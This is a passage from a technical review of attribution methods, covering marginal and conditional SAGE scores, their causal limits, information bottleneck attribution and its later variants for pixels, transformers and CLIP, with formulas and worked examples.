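The loan test is weaker evidence than it appears, because it could not have favoured conditional Shapley values over marginal ones. The test replaced features with their means, in order of their scores, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of feature i is β_i(x_i − μ_i), where β_i is the feature's weight and μ_i its mean. Replacing feature i with its mean lowers the log odds by exactly this amount, so no other ranking could have done better than ranking by marginal values. The test still illustrates what marginal values measure.

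In their health survey, adding body mass index to the features being scored lowered the conditional scores of the others, although the model was the same and did not use body mass index. A company could therefore make a sensitive feature look less important by adding correlated columns to the explanation. Marginal scores would not change, but they can miss other problems in an audit, as the example of race and postal codes showed.

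*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes this choice as a source of controversy and compares both versions of a fairness audit on four prediction tasks from US census data. Running both versions is often sensible for SAGE too. When the model computes X1 XOR X2 in the three-bit example, X3 has a marginal score of zero and a conditional score of 1/6 bit. Together, these scores show that X3 carries useful information that the model doesn't use. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist under which researchers would report such choices along with their scores.

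### Why a score is not a causal effect

Neither version of SAGE shows what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world, because both use only the model and the distribution of the data. The witness from the first section reports a coin toss correctly nine times in ten. Suppose instead that the witness speaks first, naming heads or tails at random, and someone then places the coin to match the report nine times in ten. The reports and coins have the same joint distribution in both cases, so the SAGE value of the report is 0.53 bits in both. But persuading the witness to say "heads" would affect the coin only in the second case.

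The same problem arises whenever a feature is a symptom of the outcome or shares a cause with it. Fever may help a model predict an infection, but lowering a patient's temperature does not remove the infection. A feature can also have a large effect and a low score. If a model has both age and blood pressure, and age affects the outcome only through blood pressure, an optimal model can ignore age, and the marginal score for age is then zero.

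Many papers add to the confusion by calling marginal sampling "interventional", though the intervention is on the model's inputs. Someone who loses weight will have a smaller waist and perhaps lower blood pressure, but marginal sampling can change the waist measurement and leave blood pressure as it was. Even if the response to that change describes the model accurately, it doesn't predict what would happen to the person. Sarpong and Commey point out that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state.

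*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) describes the usual axioms as often too restrictive and drops the symmetry axiom to add causal knowledge. One way is to allow only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If X1 causes its copy X3 in the three-bit example, three of the six orders remain, and the scores become 1/3 for X1, 2/3 for X2 and 0 for X3. X3 no longer gets credit for information that came from X1. But someone has to supply the causal order, and the scores still divide predictive power and do not estimate how much the label would change if someone changed X1.

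## Information bottleneck attribution: adding noise and counting the bits that pass

Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) gives the model the complete input and adds noise inside the network, whereas SAGE hides features from the model. IBA explains one prediction at a time, usually an image classifier's. Its scores are in bits, as SAGE's can be, but they measure information about the network's internal activity rather than about the label.

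### The information bottleneck principle

A recording of speech holds far more information than a transcript of the words. The transcript is an excellent summary for someone who cares about the words, and a poor one for someone who wants to identify the speaker. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used examples like this to argue that information is relevant only with respect to a second variable that one wants to predict. Call the data X, the second variable Y and the summary Z. The summary may depend on X with some randomness, but it has no other access to Y. An information bottleneck is the summary that maximises

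I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z).

The first term measures the information kept about the label Y, and the second subtracts β for every bit kept about the data X. When β is 0.1, keeping one more bit about X increases the objective only if it adds more than 0.1 bits about Y.

In the three-bit example, where Y is X1 XOR X2 and X3 is a copy of X1, the input has two bits of entropy and the label has one. Keeping the whole input gives an objective of 1 − 2β. Keeping only the value of X1 XOR X2 gives 1 − β, which is the best any summary can do when β is between 0 and 1. When β is above 1, the best summary keeps no information about the input.

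Tishby and colleagues also found the form of the best summary:

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)) / β).

Inputs that imply similar probabilities for Y tend to share a summary, and a higher β merges inputs that differ more. The right side depends on the summary itself, so their algorithm starts from a guess and updates the parts of the formula in turn. (They put β on the other term, so a large β in their paper means a more detailed summary. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) traces the convention used here to the next paper.)

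The algorithm needs a known joint distribution over a finite set of values, and no such distribution is available for photographs. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) made the principle trainable by replacing both terms with bounds. One network turns an input x into a distribution p(z|x), for example a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on x. A second network predicts the label y from a random draw of z, with probabilities f(y|z).

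The bound on the first term holds because the expected loss is never below H(Y|Z):

I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − E[log (1/f(Y|Z))].

H(Y) is fixed, so lowering the cross-entropy loss raises the bound. For the second term, they compare each p(z|x) with a reference distribution Q that does not depend on x:

I(X;Z) ≤ E[KL(p(z|X) ‖ Q(z))].

Training then minimises the loss plus β times the divergence. Drawing z at random would normally make gradients hard to compute, so the first network outputs a mean and a spread, and z is the mean plus the spread times a random number from a fixed distribution. Gradients can then pass through the mean and the spread.

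On handwritten digits, this method worked best when the summary kept roughly 10 to 100 bits about each image. The error rate rose sharply at a β of about 0.01. Above that value, the summary held fewer than log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits, which is too few to tell ten digits apart.

### Noise in a network that is already trained

Alemi and colleagues trained the whole network to compress its input. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) applied the same objective to a classifier that was already trained. Their method, information bottleneck attribution (IBA), keeps the classifier's weights fixed and learns only how much noise to add at each point of one hidden layer. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) lists IBA among the bottlenecks that people add to a network after training.

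The hidden layer of an image classifier is a grid of locations, each with several hundred numbers called channels, which respond to different patterns. Each number is an activation. IBA works in five steps:

1. Choose a hidden layer and call its activations R.
2. Run many images through the network and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every activation. The documentation of the IBA software recommends about 10,000 images.
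3. Give each activation a mask value λ between 0 and 1, and pass on Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε in place of R. The noise ε is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
4. Adjust the mask to minimise the cross-entropy loss for the chosen label plus β times the information that passes.
5. Compute the information in each activation, add it up over the channels at each location, and enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image.

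The activation passes unchanged when λ is 1, and the next layer receives only noise when λ is 0. The formula weakens the signal as it adds noise because adding noise to the full signal would increase its spread. Training fitted the later layers to activations with a certain mean and spread. The variance of Z matches that of R exactly only when λ is 0 or 1. At a constant λ of 0.5, for instance, Z has half the variance of R.

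Schulz and colleagues tested two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. In both, the chosen layer has 28 × 28 locations with 512 channels each, or 401,408 activations. Each location stands for an 8 × 8 block of pixels in a 224 × 224 image. In a picture of monkeys explained with VGG-16, the faces get up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree gets almost none. Three bits per pixel correspond to about 192 bits per location, or an average of 0.4 bits per channel.

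### From mutual information to a score for each activation

The information term in step 4 should be I(R;Z), the information that the noisy layer still carries about the original one. Computing it requires the distribution of Z over all possible images, for which there is no formula. Schulz and colleagues use a stand-in Q, in which every activation is independent and normal with its own μ and σ. This is also the distribution of pure noise. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm gives

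I(R;Z) = E[log (p(z|r)/p(z))]

= E[log (p(z|r)/q(z))] − E[log (p(z)/q(z))]

= E[KL(P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z))] − KL(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z)).

The last divergence cannot be negative, so leaving it out gives an upper bound on the mutual information. The remaining term compares two normal distributions, and that comparison has a simple formula. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, give it for means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂:

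KL = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)/(2σ₂²) − 1/2.

For an activation with the value r, Z has mean λr + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ, while Q has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Write u = (r − μ)/σ for the number of standard deviations between the activation and its mean. The score is then

−ln(1 − λ) + [(1 − λ)² + λ²u²]/2 − 1/2

in nats. The table gives it in bits.

| Mask value λ | Activation at its mean | One standard deviation away | Two standard deviations away |
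|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.19 | 4.95 |
| 0.993 | 6.50 | 7.21 | 9.35 |

The score depends on how unusual the activation is as well as on how much of it passes. At a mask value of 0.5, an activation two standard deviations from its mean scores more than twice as high as one at its mean, although both are mixed with noise in the same proportion. This makes sense as a measure of information, because unusual values are harder to guess, but two regions with equal scores need not be equally important to the prediction. The penalty is also larger for unusual activations, so optimizing the mask tends to block them first unless the prediction depends on them.

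Channels that rarely respond are an extreme case because their standard deviation is tiny, so u can be very large when one does respond. At a standard deviation of 0.01, an activation only 0.1 above its mean would score about 18 bits with the mask half open. The IBA software therefore sets a minimum standard deviation of 0.01 and separately checks for neurons that are almost never active.

The upper bound applies to the average score over images. The score for a single image is one term of that average, so it can fall below the true mutual information. For example, suppose an activation is normally distributed and λ is always 0.5. The true mutual information is then 0.5 bits and the bound is 0.64 bits, but the score is 0.46 bits for an image where the activation equals its mean.

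Replacing I(Y;Z) with the cross-entropy loss on a single image also departs from the original principle, which concerns a whole population. Zhang and colleagues defend the replacement by proving that, under their stated assumptions, minimising the loss also maximises I(Y;Z) for inputs close to the one being explained.

### One mask per image, or a network that predicts masks

Schulz and colleagues found the mask in two ways. The per-sample version fits a new mask to every image. Each mask value λ is the sigmoid of an unrestricted number α, which keeps λ between 0 and 1. α starts at 5, so λ starts at 0.993, which lets almost everything pass and hardly changes the prediction at first. The Adam optimiser then adjusts all the α values in 10 steps. Each step averages over 10 copies of the image with different noise, so one heatmap takes 100 noisy passes through the network.

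Because the optimisation runs for only 10 steps, the map may not reflect the mask that minimises the objective. With the learning rate of 1 that Schulz and colleagues use, Adam usually changes each α by at most about 1 per step. After 10 steps, α can fall to around −5, where λ is 0.007 and the score is slightly above zero.

The readout version trains a second, small network on the whole training set to predict the mask. The classifier first processes the image without noise. The second network then takes the classifier's activations at several depths as input and outputs a mask value for each activation in the chosen layer. Once trained, the second network can explain a new image without further optimisation, but it has to learn one rule that works for all images, and it isn't given the label to explain.

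Schulz and colleagues recommend the per-sample version because it performed better in their tests and needs only the means and standard deviations. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different classifier. After 10 epochs of training, the readout network's maps were less consistent and less clear than maps fitted to each sample.

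### The price, the layer and the smoothing

The information term is a sum over hundreds of thousands of activations, so a sensible β is very small. Schulz and colleagues chose β = 10/k, where k is the number of activations in the layer, after searching for the value that performed best on an image-degradation benchmark. Their software averages the information over activations instead of summing it, so its default of β = 10 is the same setting. For the ResNet-50 layer, this setting means that passing 40,000 nats adds as much to the total loss as one nat of classification loss.

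At the start, an activation one standard deviation from its mean carries 5 nats, so a typical penalty is around 50 nats. Guessing uniformly among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the image collection used in the tests, would give a loss of only 6.9 nats. The early steps therefore close most of the mask.

The next table shows the average information per activation and the accuracy of ResNet-50 with the mask applied. Without a mask, its accuracy was 76.0%. Fitted masks can raise accuracy above this because they can suppress evidence against the correct label.

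| β | Information, per-sample | Accuracy, per-sample | Information, readout | Accuracy, readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01/k | 3.174 | 100% | 1.822 | 76.1% |
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 96.3% | 0.628 | 75.6% |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100% | 0.222 | 73.5% |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4% | 0.079 | 66.0% |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7% | 0.023 | 30.2% |

It is safer to use these figures to compare values of β than to treat them as absolute amounts. For the untrained mask, Schulz and colleagues report 2.5 per activation, about half of the 5 nats their formula gives.

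Raising β from 1/k to 10/k cuts the information by more than half, while the per-sample mask still preserves nearly every prediction. At 100/k, the mask removes evidence that the network needs. At 1,000/k and above, no information passes and the map is blank. No single setting between these extremes is correct, because β expresses how much loss one is willing to accept for a simpler explanation. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) lists this dependence among the method's main weaknesses, along with the randomness from sampling the noise. A later variant, *TIB* (2026), describes a way to avoid choosing β by following the bottleneck from fully closed to fully open.

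Choosing a layer means trading off resolution against a usable bound. Late layers have coarse grids, so the enlarged map is blurry. Early layers have finer grids, but their neighbouring activations are strongly related, which makes the independence assumption much less accurate. Suppose 100 activations are exact copies of one normally distributed value, all with a mask value of 0.5. Together they carry 3.3 bits about it, because the extra copies only help to average out the noise, but adding up their separate bounds gives 64 bits.

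This inflated penalty leads the optimisation to add too much noise. Zhang and colleagues moved the bottleneck in VGG-16 step by step towards the input for a photograph containing a broom. The map highlighted the broom at the deeper layer, but at the earliest layer the information was spread almost evenly over the picture and the broom had nearly disappeared. To address this, they fit a second bottleneck to the pixels, guided by the deeper layer.

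Smoothing addresses a regular grid pattern that can appear in the map and has nothing to do with the picture. Some layers skip positions as they move across the grid, so the optimisation can open the mask only at the positions that later layers read. Schulz and colleagues blur the mask at every step of the optimisation, which forces neighbouring locations to have similar values. Blurring only the finished map would hide the pattern but leave the mask fitted to it. As a side effect of the smoothing, the mask cannot close completely at a location next to an important one.

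### What a score of zero guarantees

The formula gives zero only when λ is zero, so all the activations at a location with a score of zero have been replaced by noise that does not depend on the image. If the network still predicts the label, it did not need those activations to do so. This holds however poor the approximation Q is, because Q can only make the bound too high. Few attribution methods support a comparable conclusion, because a low score in an ordinary heatmap may simply reflect how the method distributes its scores.

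However, the network may still use a region that the guarantee shows to be unnecessary. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and the classifier combines evidence from both. The mask may hide one of them because the other is enough to predict "dog". The hidden dog then gets a score of zero, even though the unaltered network was using it. Schulz and colleagues state this limitation. In *Why did my Neural Network do that?*, a review of their paper, Elflein overstates the guarantee in one passage by saying that features with zero information certainly have no influence on the predictions.

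The guarantee covers all the closed regions of one map together, since the noise replaces them at the same time, but it does not cover combinations of regions closed in different maps. With different random noise, the optimisation could keep the left dog in one run and the right dog in the next. Each dog would then score zero in one of the maps, but removing both would leave no evidence.

The guarantee also holds only if the masked network still predicts correctly. At β = 100/k, more than half of the masked predictions were wrong, so a region with a score of zero in one of those maps may well be necessary. Relying on the guarantee therefore requires checking the masked network's output first. The guarantee is also approximate in practice because real scores are close to zero, not exactly zero, although the small amount of remaining signal is unlikely to matter unless it adds up over many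 activations.

Finally, the guarantee applies to locations in the hidden layer, not to regions of the image. An activation in the VGG-16 layer that Schulz and colleagues use depends on a patch of 60 × 60 pixels, but the enlarged map assigns its score to a block of about 8 × 8. Pixels under a dark part of the map can therefore still affect the prediction through nearby activations. Zhang and colleagues also argue that enlarging the map only approximates the information in the input, and that doing so is reasonable only for networks whose layers preserve the layout of the image. When they applied IBA to a recurrent network that classifies film reviews, IBA gave high scores to every word.

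### What the bits count

High scores are harder to interpret than zeros. Elflein points out that a poor approximation can give irrelevant regions a positive score, because the bound may be well above the true information. A bright region is one where the optimisation left the mask open. This is some evidence that the network needs the region, but the number of bits could be much too high.

Even if the bound were exact, the bits would not measure information about the label. At β = 10/k, the reported average of 0.098 bits per activation adds up to about 39,000 bits over the ResNet-50 layer, while a label with 1,000 possible values has at most 10 bits of entropy. An ideal bottleneck could pass on just the network's prediction in at most 10 bits, but a mask can only weaken activations one by one and cannot combine them into a shorter representation.

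The three-bit example shows the same restriction. The ideal summary is the single bit X1 XOR X2, but a mask on the inputs has to pass both X1 and X2. This uses two bits, so it improves the objective only if β is below 1/2. If the mask also passed X3, the true information would still be two bits, but adding up the features separately would give three. For a network that can predict from either copy, closing one of them therefore improves the objective. The closed copy then gets zero bits and the open one gets a full bit, whereas conditional SAGE gives each 1/6 bit. Schulz and colleagues warn that the same can happen in images with several objects of one class, where the mask may discard some of the evidence. An IBA map is best read as one of possibly several sets of activations that are enough for the prediction.

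The number of bits also depends on the noise. Without noise, a layer that computes continuous values can carry unlimited information, since a single real number has infinitely many digits. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that if the input has a continuous distribution, the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is infinite for almost every choice of weights. The theorem covers common activation functions such as the sigmoid, but not the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and can make the information finite.

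Using a finite dataset does not solve the problem. The information then reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of images, whenever no two images produce identical activations, so it would be the same for a good classifier and one with random weights. In *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) call such quantities vacuous and report similar problems for ReLU networks.

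Noise removes the problem by blurring the later digits. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) added a small, fixed amount of noise to every hidden layer of digit classifiers. This barely affected their accuracy and made the information depend on the weights. In IBA, the amount of noise varies with the mask, and the score grows without limit as the noise disappears. For an activation one standard deviation from its mean, the score is 3.2 bits at a mask value of 0.9, 6.6 bits at 0.99 and 10 bits at 0.999.

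The figures therefore describe the noisy channel that the method adds to the network, not the original layer. With the mask half open, a normally distributed activation transmits 0.5 bits if the noise has the same standard deviation as the signal, and 1.16 bits if the noise has half that standard deviation. Refitting the mask would offset some of this difference, but probably not all, because the mask also controls how strong a signal the next layer receives.

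Because the noise matches each activation's mean and standard deviation, multiplying a channel by a constant doesn't change the scores, provided that the next layer compensates. Unlike SAGE values, the scores generally do change under a nonlinear transformation, such as taking logarithms, even if the next layer undoes it exactly.

Schulz and colleagues hope that scores in bits will allow quantitative comparisons between models, inputs and regions. Regions of one image are the easiest to compare because they share the same layer, noise and β. Comparing two models would require at least the same kind of noise and the same β per activation. Even then, a network that spreads the same evidence over more channels could get a higher total without using more information about the image.

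## Bottlenecks at the input, across layers and in transformers

Most later versions of IBA still mix a signal with noise, but they change where the mask is applied or what it has to preserve. These changes are meant to fix problems with the original, whose maps are coarse, vary with the chosen layer and require a class label. Several of these changes also weaken the connection between the scores and bits.

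### Masking pixels instead of hidden activations

The original IBA forces a choice between a blurry map from a late layer and an inflated information penalty at an early one. Zhang and colleagues address this with InputIBA, which uses a deep layer to find the evidence and then looks for the pixels that produce it. It fits three masks in turn:

1. The deep mask is an ordinary IBA mask, fitted at a late layer.
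2. The guide mask sits on the pixels. The network processes noisy copies of the image up to the same late layer, and the optimisation adjusts the guide mask until the activations there have the same distribution as those behind the deep mask.
3. The final mask also sits on the pixels. It minimises the classification loss plus β times an information penalty that depends on the guide mask. This takes 60 optimisation steps.

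Fitting the guide mask requires comparing two distributions over hundreds of thousands of activations, using only samples from each. Zhang and colleagues use adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell the two sets of samples apart while the guide mask changes to make them harder to distinguish. The loss approximates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

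The guide mask then acts as a discount on the information penalty. Write g for a pixel's value in the guide mask, λ for its value in the final mask, and u for the number of standard deviations between the pixel and its mean. The penalty in nats is

ln[(1 − gλ)/(1 − λ)] + [(1 − λ)² + λ²(1 − g)²u²] / [2(1 − gλ)²] − 1/2.

When g is 0, this formula is the same as the one in the original IBA. When g is 1, the penalty is zero no matter how far the final mask opens. The table shows the penalty for a pixel one standard deviation from its mean, with λ set to 0.9.

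| Guide value g | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.19 bits |
| 0.5 | 2.24 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.57 bits |
| 1 | 0 bits |

Keeping the pixels that account for the deep layer's evidence therefore adds little to the penalty, while keeping the others adds as much as before. This counteracts the inflated penalty at the input, but the penalty is no longer an upper bound on mutual information. That bound requires one reference distribution for all images, and the reference here contains the image's own pixel values. A pixel can therefore pass through almost unchanged and still count as zero bits. The finished map shows the final mask, whose values lie between 0 and 1, so it isn't in bits.

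IBA's guarantee about zeros becomes more useful because it now applies to pixels instead of hidden activations. But the result still depends on the deep mask. If the deep mask keeps only the left dog in a photograph of two, the right dog's pixels get little or no discount and will probably disappear from the final map too.

InputIBA also works when the hidden layers do not preserve the layout of the input. IBA highlighted every word for the recurrent network that classifies film reviews. Zhang and colleagues applied the mask to the numbers that represent each word instead, and InputIBA highlighted the relevant words. The main drawback is that it is slow, taking 24 seconds per image for VGG-16 on a single graphics card.

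Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, also score pixels directly, but they avoid assuming that pixels are independent and normally distributed. They rely on a result that Guo, Shamai and Verdú published in 2005. Suppose we observe a pixel x only as √γ·x + ε, where ε is normal noise with variance 1 and γ is the signal-to-noise ratio. The information that this observation carries about x is

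I = ½ ∫ mmse(s) ds, with s running from 0 to γ,

in nats. Here mmse(s) is the average squared error of the best possible guess of x at signal-to-noise ratio s. Strengthening the signal provides a lot of information while the best guess is still poor, and very little once the guess is nearly perfect.

For a normally distributed pixel with variance 1, the error is 1/(1 + s), so the information is ½ ln(1 + γ). At γ = 1 this is half a bit, as for the half-open mask in the last section. The formula relating error to information also works for other distributions. A pixel that is equally often black or white never yields more than one bit, however strong the signal.

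The formula also handles redundancy. If 100 pixels are copies of one another, the best guess uses all of them, and its error falls to 1/(1 + 100s). The total at γ = 1 is then the correct 3.3 bits, whereas summing IBA's separate bounds gave 64 bits.

Nobody can compute the best guess for photographs, but a diffusion model can approximate it, because it learns to remove noise from images. The method has three steps:

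1. Train a network to choose α, the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, for every pixel. Its loss is the classifier's loss on the noisy image plus β times the average α.
2. Train a second network, the denoiser, to predict the noise in an image when each pixel has a random noise level.
3. For each pixel, integrate the denoiser's squared error up to the chosen α.

The theory behind this method is better than IBA's normal approximation, but the published procedure does not fully follow it. Chen, Li and colleagues describe minimising the signal-to-noise ratio as equivalent to minimising mutual information. Lowering α reduces the information, but the loss penalises a unit of α equally at every pixel, even if some pixels hold far more information than others. The optimisation therefore minimises a different quantity from the one in the final scores.

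The final integral also has the wrong starting point. The theorem integrates from a signal-to-noise ratio of 0, where α is minus infinity, but the formula for the scores starts at α = 0, where the signal and noise are equally strong. For the normal pixel above, this leaves out half a bit. The formula also gives a negative score to any pixel with α below 0, although mutual information cannot be negative.

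The algorithm for training the denoiser also takes a single image as input. With enough training, the denoiser could memorise that image and remove the noise perfectly, which would make every score zero. Training on many images and starting the integral much lower should correct these problems. As published, the scores are safer for ranking pixels than for measuring information.

### Tokens and layers in transformers

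A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or patches of an image, and represents each as a list of numbers. Every layer updates these numbers and uses a mechanism called attention to move information between tokens. In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied IBA to BERT, a 12-layer language model, after training it further on tasks such as classifying film reviews.

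The bottleneck sits after one layer, with a separate mask value for every number in every token. The noise and the objective are the same as in the original. Adding up the information in each token's numbers gives one score per token. In an example where BERT classified one sentence as contradicting another, the word "never" usually stood out from layer 7 onward.

The choice of layer made a large difference. On 1,000 film reviews, the bottleneck identified the important tokens best after layers 1, 8 and 9. Jiang and colleagues suggest that layer 1 works because the tokens are still distinct, so the mask can pick up the sentiment of individual words. For layers 8 and 9, they cite earlier work showing that BERT can stop there and classify almost as well. But by then attention has repeatedly moved information between tokens, so a high score at layer 9 shows that the activations at a word's position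 matter and does not necessarily show that the word itself does.

The results also depend on β. At 10⁻⁶ and below, using the activations themselves as scores gave similar results, so the bottleneck added little.

IBA's maps also depend on the choice of layer in vision transformers. In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025), IBA highlighted a barrel at one layer and different parts of the wheels at two others for the same prediction. The layer that gave the best map varied from image to image, and none was clearly best overall. Running IBA at every layer and combining the maps was slow and improved the results only for images that the model classified confidently.

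Their alternative, CoIBA, fits one mask for several layers:

1. Give each image patch a single mask value λ, which applies to all its channels and all the chosen layers. For ViT-B, a common vision transformer, these are layers 4 to 12.
2. At the first chosen layer, mix the activations with noise, as in IBA.
3. Let the next layer process the noisy activations, then mix its output with fresh noise using the same λ. Repeat this up to the last chosen layer.
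4. Adjust the mask to keep the classification loss low while letting little information through.

The mask has to treat all channels alike because a channel can represent different patterns at different layers. Sharing the mask across layers helps preserve evidence that IBA would discard at one layer. If a patch matters at layer 10, closing the mask at that patch raises the loss, so the optimisation tends to leave it open at layer 4 too.

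Write R₁ for the original activations at the first chosen layer and Z₁ to Z_L for the noisy activations at each of the L chosen layers, with Z₀ = R₁. The full objective is to maximise

I(Z_L;Y) − (1/L) Σ β_l I(Z_{l−1};Z_l).

This requires a separate β for every layer, and finding a good combination would take a long search. Hong and colleagues argue that each noisy layer shares no more information with the previous one than the layer before it did. The average is then at most the first term, I(R₁;Z₁), and the objective becomes

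I(Z_L;Y) − βI(R₁;Z₁).

Only one β remains, and CoIBA can estimate the information at the first layer with the same normal approximation as IBA.

However, the argument assumes that information falls from layer to layer, which need not be true. Processing cannot increase the information about R₁, so Z₂ can't hold more of it than Z₁ does. But Z₁ also contains noise, and Z₂ may carry more information about Z₁ as a whole than Z₁ carries about R₁. Suppose R₁ is one normally distributed value and λ is 0.5, so Z₁ holds half a bit about it. If the next layer copies Z₁ into 100 channels and adds independent noise to each, Z₂ holds 2.8 bits about Z₁. The simplified objective therefore does not provably limit the information at every layer, though it may be a good choice in practice, since it gave better maps than penalising every layer in the paper's experiments.

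The guarantee for closed patches does not depend on this assumption, and it covers all the chosen layers at once, whereas IBA's covers only one. But it still applies to positions inside the network rather than to patches of the input, because the layers before the first bottleneck may already have moved information from the closed patch to others.

Changing the model can also produce better maps. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (2025) alters how a classifier learns, then applies existing attribution methods unchanged. Because the method acts during training, it doesn't suit someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

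Some recent methods for large language models use ideas from information theory without adding a bottleneck. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a token in the prompt by how much knowing it raises the probability of the model's response. This is a form of feature removal, and it shares a difficulty with conditional sampling. A language model predicts the next token from all the previous ones, so it does not directly provide the probability with one of them unknown. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients instead. Its scores measure how strongly each token influences one possible output, the whole predicted distribution or the model's uncertainty.

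### Explaining a match without a class label

CLIP is a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. It learns to give matching images and texts similar embeddings, so there is no class label from which to compute IBA's classification loss. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, replace the label with the embedding of the other input. Their method, M2IB, explains an image by maximising

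I(Z_image; E_text) − βI(Z_image; X_image),

where Z_image is a noisy hidden layer of the image encoder and E_text is the text's embedding. To explain the text, it swaps the two roles and fits another mask.

The information about the text embedding is too hard to compute, so Wang and colleagues replace it with a bound. They assume that the text embedding e is normally distributed around v, the embedding of the noisy image, with variance 1 in every direction. Apart from a constant, the log probability of e is −½|e − v|². Both embeddings have length 1, so

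−½|e − v|² = cos(e, v) − 1.

Maximising the bound is therefore the same as maximising the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which CLIP already uses to compare images and texts. Fitting takes 1.2 seconds per pair. Changing the text changes which parts of the image the map highlights. The method also works with other models that put different kinds of data in a shared embedding space.

But cosine similarity and bits have no natural common scale. The similarity can vary by at most 2, and its weight in the objective comes from the assumed variance of 1. A variance of 0.1 would multiply that weight by ten at the same β, and more of the mask would probably stay open. Wang and colleagues find that the maps are sensitive to β, the layer and the amount of noise. Some maps highlight only part of a bridge or the sea, which they think may reflect the few patterns that CLIP relies on. A smaller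 β enlarges the highlighted area.

M2IB also no longer matches the noise to each activation. The noise always has a mean of zero and the same standard deviation σ, while the reference distribution has a standard deviation of 1. If σ is 0.5, an activation fully replaced by noise scores 0.46 bits instead of zero, although it carries no information about the image.

*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* objects that M2IB cannot show evidence against a match, because its scores are never negative. In one of its examples, the text is about a dog, but M2IB also highlights a cat's face in the image. The proposed replacement, NIB, scales a whole hidden layer by a single number λ and lets the noise shrink to zero. As λ rises from 0 to 1, NIB tracks how the cosine similarity responds to each activation. The score of an activation z_i is

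A_i = z_i × the average slope of the similarity with respect to that activation.

The scores add up to the total change in similarity between λ = 0 and λ = 1. NIB has no β, gives the same result every time, and assigns negative scores to activations that reduce the similarity.

NIB's calculation is the same as Integrated Gradients, an older attribution method, applied to a hidden layer with zero as its starting point. It is hard to see this as a bottleneck, because without noise a signal at half strength carries the same information as at full strength, and doubling it recovers the original. NIB's scores are in units of cosine similarity, and a score of zero does not guarantee that a region is unnecessary to CLIP, because the region may have raised the similarity on one part of the path from zero and lowered it on another.

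M2IB and NIB both assume that the text describes the image. This is often false for web data, and *TIB* cites a video dataset in which more than half of the captions did not match their clips. If a photograph of a dog has a caption about a train, the optimisation still favours whatever raises the similarity, and the resulting map may look like a normal explanation.

*TIB* addresses this by replacing the fixed variance of 1 with a variance σ² that a small network predicts for each sample. It divides the fit term by σ², so pairs that seem unreliable have less influence on the mask. A term proportional to log σ² keeps the network from predicting a large variance for every pair. The predicted variance also controls how much noise the mask adds.

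A high variance could simply mean that a correct caption is hard to match. To test this, *TIB* used a language model to make captions vaguer but still correct. For example, "a busy bus station" became a transit hub where travellers wait, board or change buses. With more optimisation steps, the predicted variance fell substantially for these captions but stayed high for altered captions that no longer matched. This is good evidence that the variance can distinguish vague captions from wrong ones, though only after enough optimisation. The network that predicts the variance receives only the input being explained, so a mismatch can affect its prediction only through the fit to the other input.

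*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) connects attribution to counterfactuals, which are changes to an input that would alter the prediction. It restricts these changes to the part of the series that the bottleneck keeps.

### Revealing information gradually

The methods that fit a mask end with one set of open and closed features. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) presents Reveal-IG, which avoids having to choose one set. It gives every feature a distribution of possible values and gradually narrows it around the actual value. At each stage, it measures how the model's average output changes and divides the change among the features.

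For images, each colour value of each pixel starts with a normal distribution that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, after the usual rescaling of the data. It ends centred on the actual value, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The score of feature i is

a_i = ∫ [(∂G/∂μ_i) dμ_i + (∂G/∂ℓ_i) dℓ_i],

where G is the average output, μ_i is the mean of the feature's distribution and ℓ_i is the logarithm of its variance. The two parts measure the effects of moving the distribution towards the actual value and of narrowing it. Together, the scores of all features add up to the total change in G.

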